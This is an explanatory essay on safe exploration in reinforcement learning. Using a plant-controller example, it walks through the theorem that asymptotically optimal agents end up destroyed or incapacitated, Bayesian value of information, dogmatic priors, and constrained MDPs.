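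Careful timing does not help either. Suppose the plant runs for T steps and the controller first uses B on step k. It loses 0.5(k − 1) by waiting in the good plant and 0.5(T − k + 1) after the crack in the bad plant. These losses sum to 0.5T for every k, so waiting longer reduces the loss in the bad plant by exactly as much as it increases the loss in the good plant.

The argument concerns a single pair of environments, which is enough to rule out a guarantee that covers both. (Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a related theorem for agents that must succeed in all computable environments.)

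### What breaks the argument

The proof requires the controller to see the same history in both plants until it uses B. If anything it observes earlier depends on the type of plant, it can use B more often in good plants than in bad ones. With p_good and p_bad for the two probabilities, the losses add up to

$$0.5\,\bigl(1-(p_{\text{good}}-p_{\text{bad}})\bigr),$$

which falls to zero as the controller gets better at telling the plants apart.

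If the controller can wait, even a weak signal can correct its false pessimism before it ever tries B. For example, a sensor on the vessel wall might give a warning on 60% of steps in a bad plant and 40% in a good one, independently at each step. The controller runs A for 101 steps, then uses B only if most of the readings were free of warnings. It makes the wrong choice about 2% of the time in either plant. Apart from the short wait, its expected loss is about 0.01 per step in both plants, compared with at least 0.25 in one of them without the sensor.

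Outside help works in the same way. An engineer who knows the vessel would give different advice in the two plants, so the controller can use the advice to tell them apart. In Kosoy's method, the learner hands some decisions to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The method assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. But if the engineer knows no more about the vessel than the controller does, the advice is the same in both plants and the limit of 0.25 still holds.

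Prior knowledge can rule out one of the two plants before the controller starts. Plaut and colleagues describe research in which the agent knows in advance exactly which actions cause catastrophe. Other work they cite assumes only that the agent knows one fully safe policy and returns to its starting point from time to time. The plant controller already has a safe policy, using A, but this doesn't help it because the plant never resets. A controller could also start with probabilities for the two types of plant and choose the setting with the higher expected reward, but the choice would be only as good as the probabilities.

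Kosoy argues that assuming prior knowledge is not a strong assumption for any task that people can do, because people already have the knowledge. Getting that knowledge into the algorithm is difficult, since much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

The loss calculation also assumes that a cracked vessel stays cracked. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the opposite assumption, recoverability, by comparing two agents. One follows the worst policy up to some step and then switches to the best policy, while the other follows the best policy throughout. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected future rewards after the switch shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. In the bad plant, the difference stays at 0.5 per step. If a crew could replace the vessel, a crack would be a one-time loss, and a controller with enough time left should try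 B.

### Trials that are fatal only sometimes

Real dangers are often less clear-cut. Suppose each use of B cracks the vessel with a small probability q and otherwise yields 1, and the controller can switch back to A between uses. Plaut and colleagues model this kind of risk by assigning each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The plant's chance of surviving k uses of B is therefore (1 − q)^k.

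With q at 0.001, forced exploration is far less dangerous. On the constant schedule, the probability of survival falls to 0.0067 after a million steps instead of a thousand. On the 1/t schedule, the controller uses B about seven times in a million steps, and the vessel survives with probability 0.993. That probability still tends to zero, but it takes about 10^602 steps to fall to one half, so the limit doesn't matter in practice.

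These figures assume that the controller uses B only to explore. But a successful trial of B yields 1, twice as much as A, so a controller that averages its past rewards will switch to B after the first success and use it on almost every step. Exploration has made it too optimistic about B. The vessel then has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. On average, B yields a total of 999 before the vessel cracks, while A yields the same total in 1,998 steps and continues to produce.

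Whether B is worth using depends on q and on how long the plant has to run. In a plant that will close after 100 steps, B earns about 95 on average and A earns 50, so the risk may be acceptable if lost production is the only harm. The controller has to know q to make that judgement, but a plant where q is 0.001 gives the same rewards as one where q is 0 until the vessel cracks, so only a crack can prove that B is dangerous.

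Surviving many trials is evidence too, but rejecting a q of 0.001 at the usual 5% level takes 2,995 uses without a crack, because a vessel with that q has a 5% chance of lasting that long. A safety test of this kind is therefore convincing only if a dangerous vessel would probably crack during it.

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, but allow that it may sometimes detect close calls. For example, a hairline crack that appears well before the vessel fails would let the controller stop in time.

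A learner gets many warnings when harm builds up in small amounts. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a player who chooses among slot machines, each paying between −1 and 1 per round, and who must stop for good once an initial budget runs out. Their examples are an investor who goes broke and a medical trial that ends early because too many patients do badly. A policy's expected total is roughly its chance of never going broke multiplied by what it would earn if it could not go broke. They prove that for any policy, there is a set of machines on which some other policy earns more, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

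Timing matters in this problem, however, because schedules such as 1/t explore most at the start, when the budget is smallest. Riou and colleagues recommend playing whatever seems to work until the budget has grown, and only then exploring to find the machine with the highest average.

The machine with the highest average payoff may not be the one least likely to bankrupt the player. Suppose the player has a budget of 3 units. A machine that wins 1 unit in 30% of rounds and loses 1 unit in 10% gains an average of 0.20 units per round, and a player who sticks with it has about a 4% chance of going broke. A machine that wins 1 unit in 60% of rounds and loses 1 unit in 35% has a higher average gain, 0.25 units, but the chance of going broke is about 20%. With a budget of 30 units, that chance drops below one in ten million, so a player who has saved up first can safely move to the machine with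 the higher average.

The plant controller has no such option, because the rewards it collects from setting A do not strengthen the vessel. Its first use of B in a bad plant still ends production, however long it waits.

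## Why an agent guaranteed to become optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated

The plant controller has only one dangerous action and can learn what it does only by trying it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even in richer environments, an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment cannot avoid trying everything. Given one assumption about its actual environment, such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to destroy itself. This holds however the agent decides when to explore.

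### Strong and weak optimality

The theorem covers far more than MDPs. An environment here is any rule that a computer program can use to calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. The rule may change over time, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it correctly identifies the current step number as prime or composite, and 0 otherwise.

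All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is now a weighted average of future rewards instead of a sum, so it also lies between 0 and 1. After a history h, V*(h) is the value of the best policy from that point on, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy π. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two ways in which the gap between them can close:

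- Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment.
- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment.

Suppose an agent faces two slot machines, one of which pays more on average. If it plays the worse machine on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise, it can meet the weak standard, because the fraction of steps it spends on the worse machine approaches zero. It fails the strong standard, because each time it plays the worse machine, its expected payoff again falls short of the optimum by the same amount.

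### The first theorem

An event is anything that is true or false of the agent's complete history, such as "the vessel cracks at some point". An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting real chances to cause it. More precisely, there must be a program for choosing actions, a type of situation that a program can recognise, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero. The situation must recur forever, and following the program for k steps from it must cause the event with probability at least ε every time. If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

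The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, under which the value of a policy never approaches 1 in the true environment, so no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if it gives 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth, the value never exceeds about 0.905 with a discount factor of 0.99. The bad plant satisfies the assumption because setting A yields only 0.5 per step, but the good plant violates it because setting B yields 1 forever.

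By Theorem 1, if the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues leave the event "the agent gets destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. For sceptics, they offer a formal version in which a person at a computer terminal reads the history and answers whether the agent seems to have been destroyed.

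If the agent is never destroyed, destruction must have become inaccessible to it. The paper calls this incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can normally do many things that would destroy it. To lose all those options, it would have to lose most of its other abilities too. The paper gives the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient a means of self-destruction.

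### The Try Everything lemma

The proof depends on a lemma about any computable way of acting, any recognisable situation that recurs forever and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow that way of acting for m steps, starting from that situation.

Suppose a strongly optimal controller runs a plant where the reward never exceeds 0.5 per step. It can open a relief valve at any time, but doing so forfeits that step's reward. It opens the valve three times, gains nothing and never opens it again.

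A second plant could behave exactly like the first until someone opens the valve for the fourth time, then give a reward of 1 on that step and every later step. Adding a counter to a program for the first plant is enough to simulate the second, so the second plant is computable and the guarantee covers it. The controller has the same experience in both plants, so it never opens the valve a fourth time in the second plant either. There, the best available value is 1 at every step, while the controller's value is at most 0.5. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

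The probability that the controller stops after exactly three openings must therefore be zero. The same argument works for any other number, so with probability 1 it never stops. The argument needs the No Heaven assumption because a controller whose own value approached 1 would have no gap to close between its value and the optimal value, and could safely ignore the imagined plant.

The proof covers behaviour that takes several steps by adding one step at a time. Suppose the controller often carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step procedure but no longer completes it. In an imagined plant where one more completion brings maximal reward forever, the controller repeatedly stops one step short of that reward. Each time it stops, it falls short of optimal performance, so to become optimal it has to complete the procedure again.

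The agent must still run these trials after seeing more evidence of danger, because the imagined environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far. Similarly, a guarantee that covers both the good plant and the bad one forces the controller to use setting B.

### From endless trials to certain destruction

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some k-step program has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time the right situation comes up. By the lemma, the agent runs this program infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n runs that do not overlap is at most

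$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which tends to zero as n grows. The agent can survive forever only if the opportunities for destruction eventually stop.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) had already remarked that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, since a trap might contain hidden treasure. The theorem makes that remark precise.

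### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent may pass up opportunities that are rare enough, so Theorem 2 requires more frequent ones. A situation occurs regularly if it takes up a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. Under No Heaven, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, again with probability 1.

For example, a hatch above a shaft might be open only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes a fatal fall accessible infinitely often but not regularly. A strongly optimal agent will eventually jump, while a weakly optimal one may stay away forever.

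The earlier argument applies directly to dangers that take a single action, but the published proof seems to have a gap for behaviour that takes more than one. It shows that the agent cannot regularly stop one step short of the imagined reward, but its conclusion, that the agent does so only finitely often, is a stronger claim.

The difference matters for a very short-sighted agent. Suppose its discount factor is 0.5 and its usual action gives a reward of 0.9 per step. A two-step alternative gives 0 on the first step. Even if the second step led to maximal reward forever, the alternative's value at the start would be only 0.5, so it is never worth starting. The agent still has to test the first step now and then, but it can turn back each time, and weak optimality tolerates these increasingly rare mistakes. This doesn't protect the known weakly optimal agents, which, according to Cohen and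 colleagues, try everything anyway.

### Forgiven disasters and unforgiven caution

Researchers already knew that low-regret learners fall into traps. The new theorem is more surprising because asymptotic optimality ignores losses from past mistakes, even for an agent stuck in a trap. The standard still leaves no room for caution, because a controller that never tries B may fall short of it forever, whereas one that destroys its plant meets it from then on. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, but it bothered him that his caution might be making him miss out all the time without his ever knowing.

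An imagined environment can also discourage exploration. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an agent that starts with a strong belief that the world behaves normally as long as it follows one fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. While the agent follows the policy, nothing it sees can count against this belief, so it never deviates unless it expects almost no reward from the policy. They call such a starting belief a dogmatic prior, and it makes the agent falsely pessimistic about exploring. Asymptotic optimality rules out this behaviour, but only by requiring the agent to explore every possibility of high reward, even when it can also imagine that exploring leads to catastrophe.

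### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

Cohen and colleagues apply their result to three known Bayesian designs. In each, the agent assigns a probability to every possible environment and updates these probabilities from experience.

Thompson sampling began as a method for slot machines. Leike and colleagues generalized it to an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for an "effective horizon", which is long enough to cover nearly all the reward it currently cares about, and then draws again. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. When the agent acts on an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards fall short and that environment becomes less probable.

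Suppose the controller assigns a 1% probability to the plant being good. Running A provides no evidence about this, so the probability stays at 1%. On average, the controller draws the good plant once in a hundred draws and then uses B, which cracks the vessel if the plant is bad.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap shrinks to zero, a property called optimality in mean. They also showed that their agent is not strongly optimal and left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal.

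BayesExp normally does whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it also estimates its information gain, the amount by which exploring would change its beliefs. When this estimate exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, the agent explores for an entire effective horizon, choosing whatever it expects to learn the most from. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. BayesExp explores its environment more thoroughly than Thompson sampling, which tries only policies that would be best in some environment it still considers possible.

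Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal, and for years nobody knew whether a randomised one could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that a randomised agent called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", is strongly optimal as long as it doesn't become ever more farsighted. Randomness helps because the probability of exploring can shrink to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often.

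Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, and is more likely to follow one if it expects to learn more from it. The probability of taking the next step of a particular ten-step expedition is at most 1 in 1,100. Inq also decides again at each step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition. Its starting beliefs leave it only a finite amount to learn, so its total probability of exploring shrinks to zero.

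All three agents try everything, even in environments that violate No Heaven. The simple epsilon-greedy rule is not among them because it fails to become optimal in some computable environments. For example, if ε shrinks as 1/t, the agent may never discover something that is visible only on steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rule is still unsafe, because an agent following this schedule destroys a bad plant with probability 1.

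### How far the result reaches

The guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, however far-fetched. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post presenting the result, objected that this includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that we know they won't, so we can do well without exploring so exhaustively. The post's author, who worked on the paper with Hutter, replied that we are only "pretty sure" about physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us either to forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies, or to destroy ourselves.

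The objection does weaken the result, since a sensible engineer would not open a valve for the thousandth time because the next attempt might bring an enormous reward. But ruling out absurd environments does not defeat the argument, which requires only one environment that fits the agent's experience so far and rewards the untried action. In the plant example, that environment is an ordinary plant with a sound vessel.

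No real computer program can have the full guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter show this for deterministic programs with an environment that runs a copy of the agent and gives a reward of 1 only for the action the agent does not choose. Random choices do not help much, since an environment can calculate the agent's probabilities and reward the less likely action. The theorem therefore applies in full only to idealised agents. A real program with a guarantee for a smaller class of environments faces the same problem if that class includes both the good plant and the bad one.

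The result also doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. An asymptotically optimal agent remains so even if it spends its first million steps on a safe routine, because the definitions concern only the limit. If a plant will close before those steps end, the agent's exploration poses no danger to it, but the guarantee of good performance also gives the owner no benefit during the plant's lifetime. In the paper's small test, a grid with hidden traps, the three agents explored until they fell into a trap.

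"Incapacitated" covers some harmless outcomes, too. By the paper's own account, the word does not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. The definition also counts an event as accessible only if its probability is at least some fixed ε at every opportunity. If engineers keep improving a vessel so that the risk of cracking it halves with each trial, the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, so cracking counts as inaccessible. If the first trial has a 1% chance of cracking the vessel, the total risk over all trials stays below 2%, and the controller loses none of its useful abilities. Parents do something similar when they arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring could lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

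### Guarantees that escape the theorem

One way to avoid this problem is to assume that mistakes are recoverable. Leike and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and mild conditions on discounting, the average regret per step of any agent that is optimal in mean shrinks to zero. But the assumption excludes the danger, so the result doesn't help with a plant that can be permanently lost.

Another way is to require only Bayes-optimality, meaning that the agent maximises expected reward according to its starting beliefs. Such an agent can weigh a possible heaven against a possible hell, and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. But Bayes-optimality guarantees little by itself, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of starting beliefs, and even the agent with the dogmatic prior fully meets the standard.

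A third option is to judge the agent against a benchmark other than the best possible policy. Mentee, an agent from the same paper, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and eventually performs at least as well as that mentor. It doesn't have to search for hidden sources of high reward that the mentor would never look for.

Plaut and colleagues prove more under stronger assumptions. Their agent earns high reward and avoids catastrophe even though some actions are irreversible, provided it has a mentor and local generalization holds. Local generalization means that what the mentor does safely in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. This assumption rules out many of the environments the theorem relies on, such as one where a familiar action suddenly has a completely different effect while nothing else changes.

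A commenter on the post proposed measuring an agent against the best performer in some limited class of algorithms. It is hard to find a class that excludes lucky guesses. The class of all fast programs, for example, includes one that happens to choose setting B in a good plant and another that happens to stay with A in a bad one. A cautious agent would look bad by comparison in at least one of the plants. Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for general environments that both promises more than matching a benchmark and avoids dooming the agent.

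## Agents that explore only when they expect it to pay

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the different ways its environment might work, so it can estimate how much trying an action would improve its later choices. This expected improvement is called the value of information. The agent tries the action only if this value is larger than the reward it expects to lose by trying it, so it doesn't need a rule that forces it to explore.

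AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis, has no separate exploration rule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores only when it expects the result to be useful, unlike agents that receive a bonus for novelty, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

### When a trial is worth its price

Whether the plant controller should try B depends almost entirely on whether it can undo the trial. Let p be its credence, or assigned probability, that the plant is good. Suppose B does no lasting damage, so the controller can return to A after one bad step. With a discount factor of 0.99, and with values expressed as weighted averages of future rewards, trying B has a value of 1 in a good plant and 0.495 in a bad one. Running A forever has a value of 0.5. Trying B is therefore better whenever p is above about 1%, so even a very pessimistic controller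 will do it.

In the actual plant, the first use of B is permanent. B is worth 1 in a good plant and 0 in a bad one, so its expected value is p, and the controller uses B only if p is above one half. The controller still learns which kind of plant it has, but it has no decision left that the information could improve, so the value of information is zero. The threshold of one half applies when lost production is the only harm. If the owner counts a cracked vessel as a loss of 4 per step, p has to exceed 90%.

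Running A yields the same rewards in both plants, so it never changes the controller's credence, as in the two-worlds argument. With a credence of 0.3, the controller runs A forever, even in a good plant, but with a credence of 0.6 it uses B on the first step, even in a bad one.

If an agent that values information can gather evidence while it waits, it may postpone a dangerous action that it would otherwise take immediately. For example, the sensor gives a warning on 60% of steps in a bad plant and 40% in a good one. A controller with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.6 per step from using B at once, but about 0.79 per step over a long run if it first collects 101 readings and follows the majority.

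### Estimating the value of information

To calculate the value of information exactly, an agent has to plan for every belief it might later hold. This is usually far too much work, so practical methods approximate it. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, start from what an agent would gain by learning an action's true value. Let q_a be the unknown value of action a, and m the expected value of the action that currently looks best. For any other action, the expected value of perfect information is

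$$\text{VPI}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\;q_a-m)\right].$$

Values of q_a below m add nothing because they would not change the agent's choice. For the action that looks best, the gain comes from discovering that it is worse than the runner-up. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of expected value and VPI. As the agent becomes surer of the values, VPI shrinks towards zero and it gradually stops exploring.

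Dearden and colleagues point out that VPI is only an upper bound on what a single trial can teach. Treating it as the trial's actual value can be dangerous when the action is permanent. Suppose a controller with a credence of 0.4 uses this rule to choose between running A for good and using B. B has an expected value of 0.4 and a VPI of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total of 0.6 exceeds A's 0.5, so the controller uses B, although the gamble is worth only 0.4. The extra 0.2 is what a perfectly reliable inspection of the vessel would be worth, because it would give the answer before the controller committed to B.

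An estimate that looks only one step ahead can also be too low. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it may give a very limited view of what an action could reveal. If a controller's credence is 30%, one clear reading from the sensor raises it to 39%. That isn't enough to change its decision, so a short-sighted controller would assign the reading no value and give up nothing to get it, even though 101 readings would almost settle the question.

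### How a sensible agent can abandon the better option

Value-driven exploration can leave an agent with a false belief even when nothing is dangerous. Suppose an old slot machine pays 1 unit in half of rounds, while a new one pays 1 unit in either 70% or 30% of rounds, with equal probability. For a player with a discount factor of 0.99, the best strategy is to play the new machine until its failures outnumber its successes by four, then return to the old one for good. If the new machine is better, bad luck still makes the player give up on it about 3.4% of the time.

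Researchers call this incomplete learning, and *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists proofs of it going back to Rothschild in 1974. According to the survey, the result depends on discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that a version of the optimal rule for players who do not discount the future leads to complete learning.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should explore early and then stop. One action always yields 0.5. The other yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on. The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that the second action will always yield 0. It divides the rest among the possible values of i, giving each a probability of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), so its credence that the action yields 1 from step 0 is 1/4.

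If the agent tries the second action at once and it pays, the agent keeps using it, for a value of 1. If it doesn't pay, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to the first action. The expected value is

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never exploring.

Now suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the credence that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most

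$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. To be worthwhile, the trial would need about a 1 in 11 chance of success. Waiting doesn't help, because however long the agent waits, its credence that the action has started to pay stays below 1 in 103.

Stopping is the right decision given the agent's beliefs, but it may still be a mistake. If the action starts to give a reward of 1 per step at step 150, the agent will never find out and will keep collecting 0.5 per step.

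The same can happen to AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter report a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior (its starting probabilities) can be even weakly optimal in all computable environments.

### A prior that punishes every deviation

The dogmatic prior devised by Leike and Hutter shows how much the starting probabilities can matter. Their construction begins with an ordinary prior ξ, which gives some probability to every computable environment. They then choose any computable policy π and a small number ε, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior mixes the two:

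$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation from π leads to hell. As long as it follows π, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can change the weights. A deviation is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is more than ε.

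If π is "always run A", a controller that has learned to expect 0.5 per step never uses B. This happens even when the prior isn't extreme. With ε at 0.4, the agent is only 71% sure that deviating leads to hell, but it still expects at most 0.29 from deviating.

For the agent's fear to last, the punishment it expects must come only after it deviates. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* explains that an agent that believed it was already in hell would soon learn otherwise from its rewards. The commenter instead describes an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid" because the hell it fears looks just like the normal world until it prints something else.

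An agent with this prior updates its beliefs correctly, learns to predict its own rewards and maximises expected reward, but it can do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent committed to that policy averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

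They note two important exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at this task because later punishment doesn't affect its choices. In ergodic MDPs, a Bayes-optimal agent that becomes ever more farsighted also becomes strongly optimal, because these environments contain no inescapable hell.

The prior matters more for an agent than for a program that only predicts a sequence. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so changing the programming language that defines its prior adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that no similar result can hold for AIXI, whose starting bias can last forever.

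*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests solving the problem by adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling. The agent would then test whether the actions it avoids are as bad as it predicts, but this would also bring back the trials that destroy a bad plant. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

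### A prior that is too hopeful

A bad prior can also make an agent reckless. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with two slot machines that pay 1 unit with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000 on each pull. The Bayesian agents differed in the probability they assigned to the world being risky. An "infra-Bayesian" agent did not assign a probability to this and chose the machine with the best worst-case expected reward.

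| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The Bayesian agents in the table all use the same decision rule, but in the mostly risky setting the wrong prior raises the catastrophe rate from 4% to 65%. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. At that rate, an agent that always chose the dangerous machine would have a catastrophe in about 63% of risky worlds, so the hopeful agent's ability to learn gave it almost no protection. Thompson sampling did no better, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

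The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this failure but loses reward in safe worlds, where it stays away from a harmless machine just as a falsely pessimistic agent would. Over 100 pulls, the better machine yields 40 units more than the other on average, and the agent's median regret is 39.6, nearly all of that difference.

### Whether imagined traps leave evidence elsewhere

*Musings on Exploration* accepts that a bad prior can lock AIXI into a baseless fear, but argues that this will rarely matter in practice. Early on, the agent can leave doubtful decisions to a human. Once the agent knows something about the world, the post argues, most imagined traps should fail for one of two reasons.

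AIXI halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A world in which some harmless-looking action triggers a disaster needs an additional physical law that applies only to that action. If the law takes 20 bits to describe, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the probability of the same world without the law.

The other reason is that an agent can usually find evidence of a real danger without triggering it. Small nuclear tests and models show what a full arsenal would do. If a huge particle accelerator could make the vacuum of space collapse, the physical laws that allow this should have effects detectable at lower energies. An imagined trap causes lasting trouble only if the agent can't tell whether the action is harmless without trying it.

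Indirect evidence from the plant's sensor can be powerful. A controller that starts with a 1% credence in the good plant needs 12 more clear readings than warnings to raise that credence above one half. In a good plant this takes about 60 steps, and the controller doesn't have to use B. The argument from evidence seems sound wherever such a source exists. But the original plant has no sensor, and the author gives no reason to think that every real danger comes with one.

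The complexity argument is weaker because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can come from a language in which ordinary programs are only slightly longer (7 bits for ε = 0.01). They consider such a language unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

A complexity penalty also fails to remove a fear if the imagined loss is large enough. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use this deliberately in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. In their design, actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. If a K-bit program can recognise an event that has never happened, and L is larger than 2^K up to a constant factor, the agent will not be the first to cause that event. For K = 20, that threshold is roughly a million. The agent avoids good new events as well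 as bad ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen accept some false pessimism in exchange for safety.

Many realistic traps also need no additional physical law. For example, a vessel too weak to contain a stronger reaction is an ordinary object, so complexity gives the controller little reason to favor one plant over the other.

### How the division into hypotheses decides what counts as a trap

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* objected that the claim about evidence is "not quite true". The commenter worried that some simple hypotheses may predict well on purpose until a critical moment and then turn manipulative, leaving the agent with no earlier evidence against them. The commenter also argued that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses.

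In the commenter's example, action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If we treat this as one environment with random outcomes, the agent knows enough to choose A, and no policy has a higher expected reward. But we can also treat it as a set of environments in which each action has a fixed result, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. A is then a trap in some environments, and B is a trap in others.

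The second description makes the problem unlearnable. Learning theory calls a class of environments learnable if an agent can achieve low regret in every one of them. As *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains, no agent can do this if the class contains two environments that swap heaven and hell. Yet a Bayesian agent's best choice is still A, because its decisions depend only on the overall probabilities, however we divide them up.

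This is a good objection to treating "contains a trap" as a simple fact about the world, and it shows that an unlearnable class can still have a clear best policy. But it doesn't make the gamble safer, since the agent that takes A goes to hell 30% of the time under either description. It also doesn't show that the probabilities are right. The commenter imagines that quantum events, which seem random to us, are predictable under some deeper theory. A strategy that is optimal by our present probabilities might then look suicidal to someone who knew that theory.

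The vacuum-collapse example challenges the claim about evidence more directly. Suppose a controlled collapse of the vacuum is the only way to escape the heat death of the universe, and we can learn whether we could control it only through high-energy experiments that might set off an uncontrolled collapse. As far as the commenter knows, this is consistent with current physics. In that case, nobody could get the evidence safely. One possible case cannot refute a claim about most traps, but it shows that an agent cannot count on finding a safe test.

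The commenter adds that if we had a theory that gave a probability to each kind of vacuum, there would again be a best strategy, though it might end in disaster. The commenter concludes that we can't realistically build an agent that is almost certain to handle every trap, but we can aim for one that acts optimally given our beliefs. In the plant example, an agent given the engineers' credence will use B if that credence is above one half. If the engineers are wrongly pessimistic, the agent will be too, and without further evidence it will run A forever.

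## Learning under a limit on expected harm

Whether the plant controller should risk trying setting B depends on how its owner weighs a cracked vessel against lost production. Many owners would find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than to make that comparison. The usual way to state such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It extends an ordinary MDP by giving each step a cost, which measures harm, as well as a reward, and by setting a budget d for the total cost.

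### A budget for harm

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the agent's task as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]\le d$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm is at most a limit d. Extra reward cannot make up for exceeding this limit.

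Suppose the plant now works in batches, each in a new vessel. A gentle method earns 50 per batch and never cracks the vessel. A fast method earns 90 on average but cracks the vessel in 5% of batches. Expected harm is limited to 0.01 cracks per batch. The best permitted policy chooses the fast method with probability 0.2 for each batch. On average, it cracks 1% of vessels and earns 58 per batch.

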